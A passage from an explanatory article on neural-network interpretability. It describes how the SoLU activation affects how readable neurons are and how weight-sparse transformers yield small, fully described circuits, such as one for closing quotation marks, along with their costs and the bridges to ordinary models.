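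In blinded tests, people quickly found a plausible meaning for 60% of the neurons in models that use the SoLU activation function, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The two kinds of model performed about equally well. The share of readable neurons in GPT-2 is therefore partly a result of how OpenAI designed the model, and may be a poor guide to language models in general.

But the improvement may be partly an illusion. To maintain the models' performance, the researchers added a layer norm after SoLU, and this can undo the shrinking. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation makes the two patterns equally long again. A concept spread over several neurons can therefore pass through the layer as small activations, which a person looking for high ones would ignore. Anthropic found some evidence that this happens, and warns that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding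 others. Counting readable neurons doesn't reveal this, because the count doesn't measure how much of the model's computation those neurons do.

### Training with most weights at zero

A more drastic change is to remove most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models much like GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

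The OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with the rest of the model held at its average values. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

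The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

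Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method, although the shared mistake doesn't prove it.

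*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to understand but worse at prediction. Increasing the size improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even their small models have some neurons with several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

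A readable model trained from scratch doesn't explain a model that already exists, such as GPT-2. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

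The bridges are a preliminary result, but they suggest how a second training run could help explain an existing model. They translate whole activation patterns, so a readable neuron in the sparse model may correspond to a mixture of many neurons in the ordinary one.
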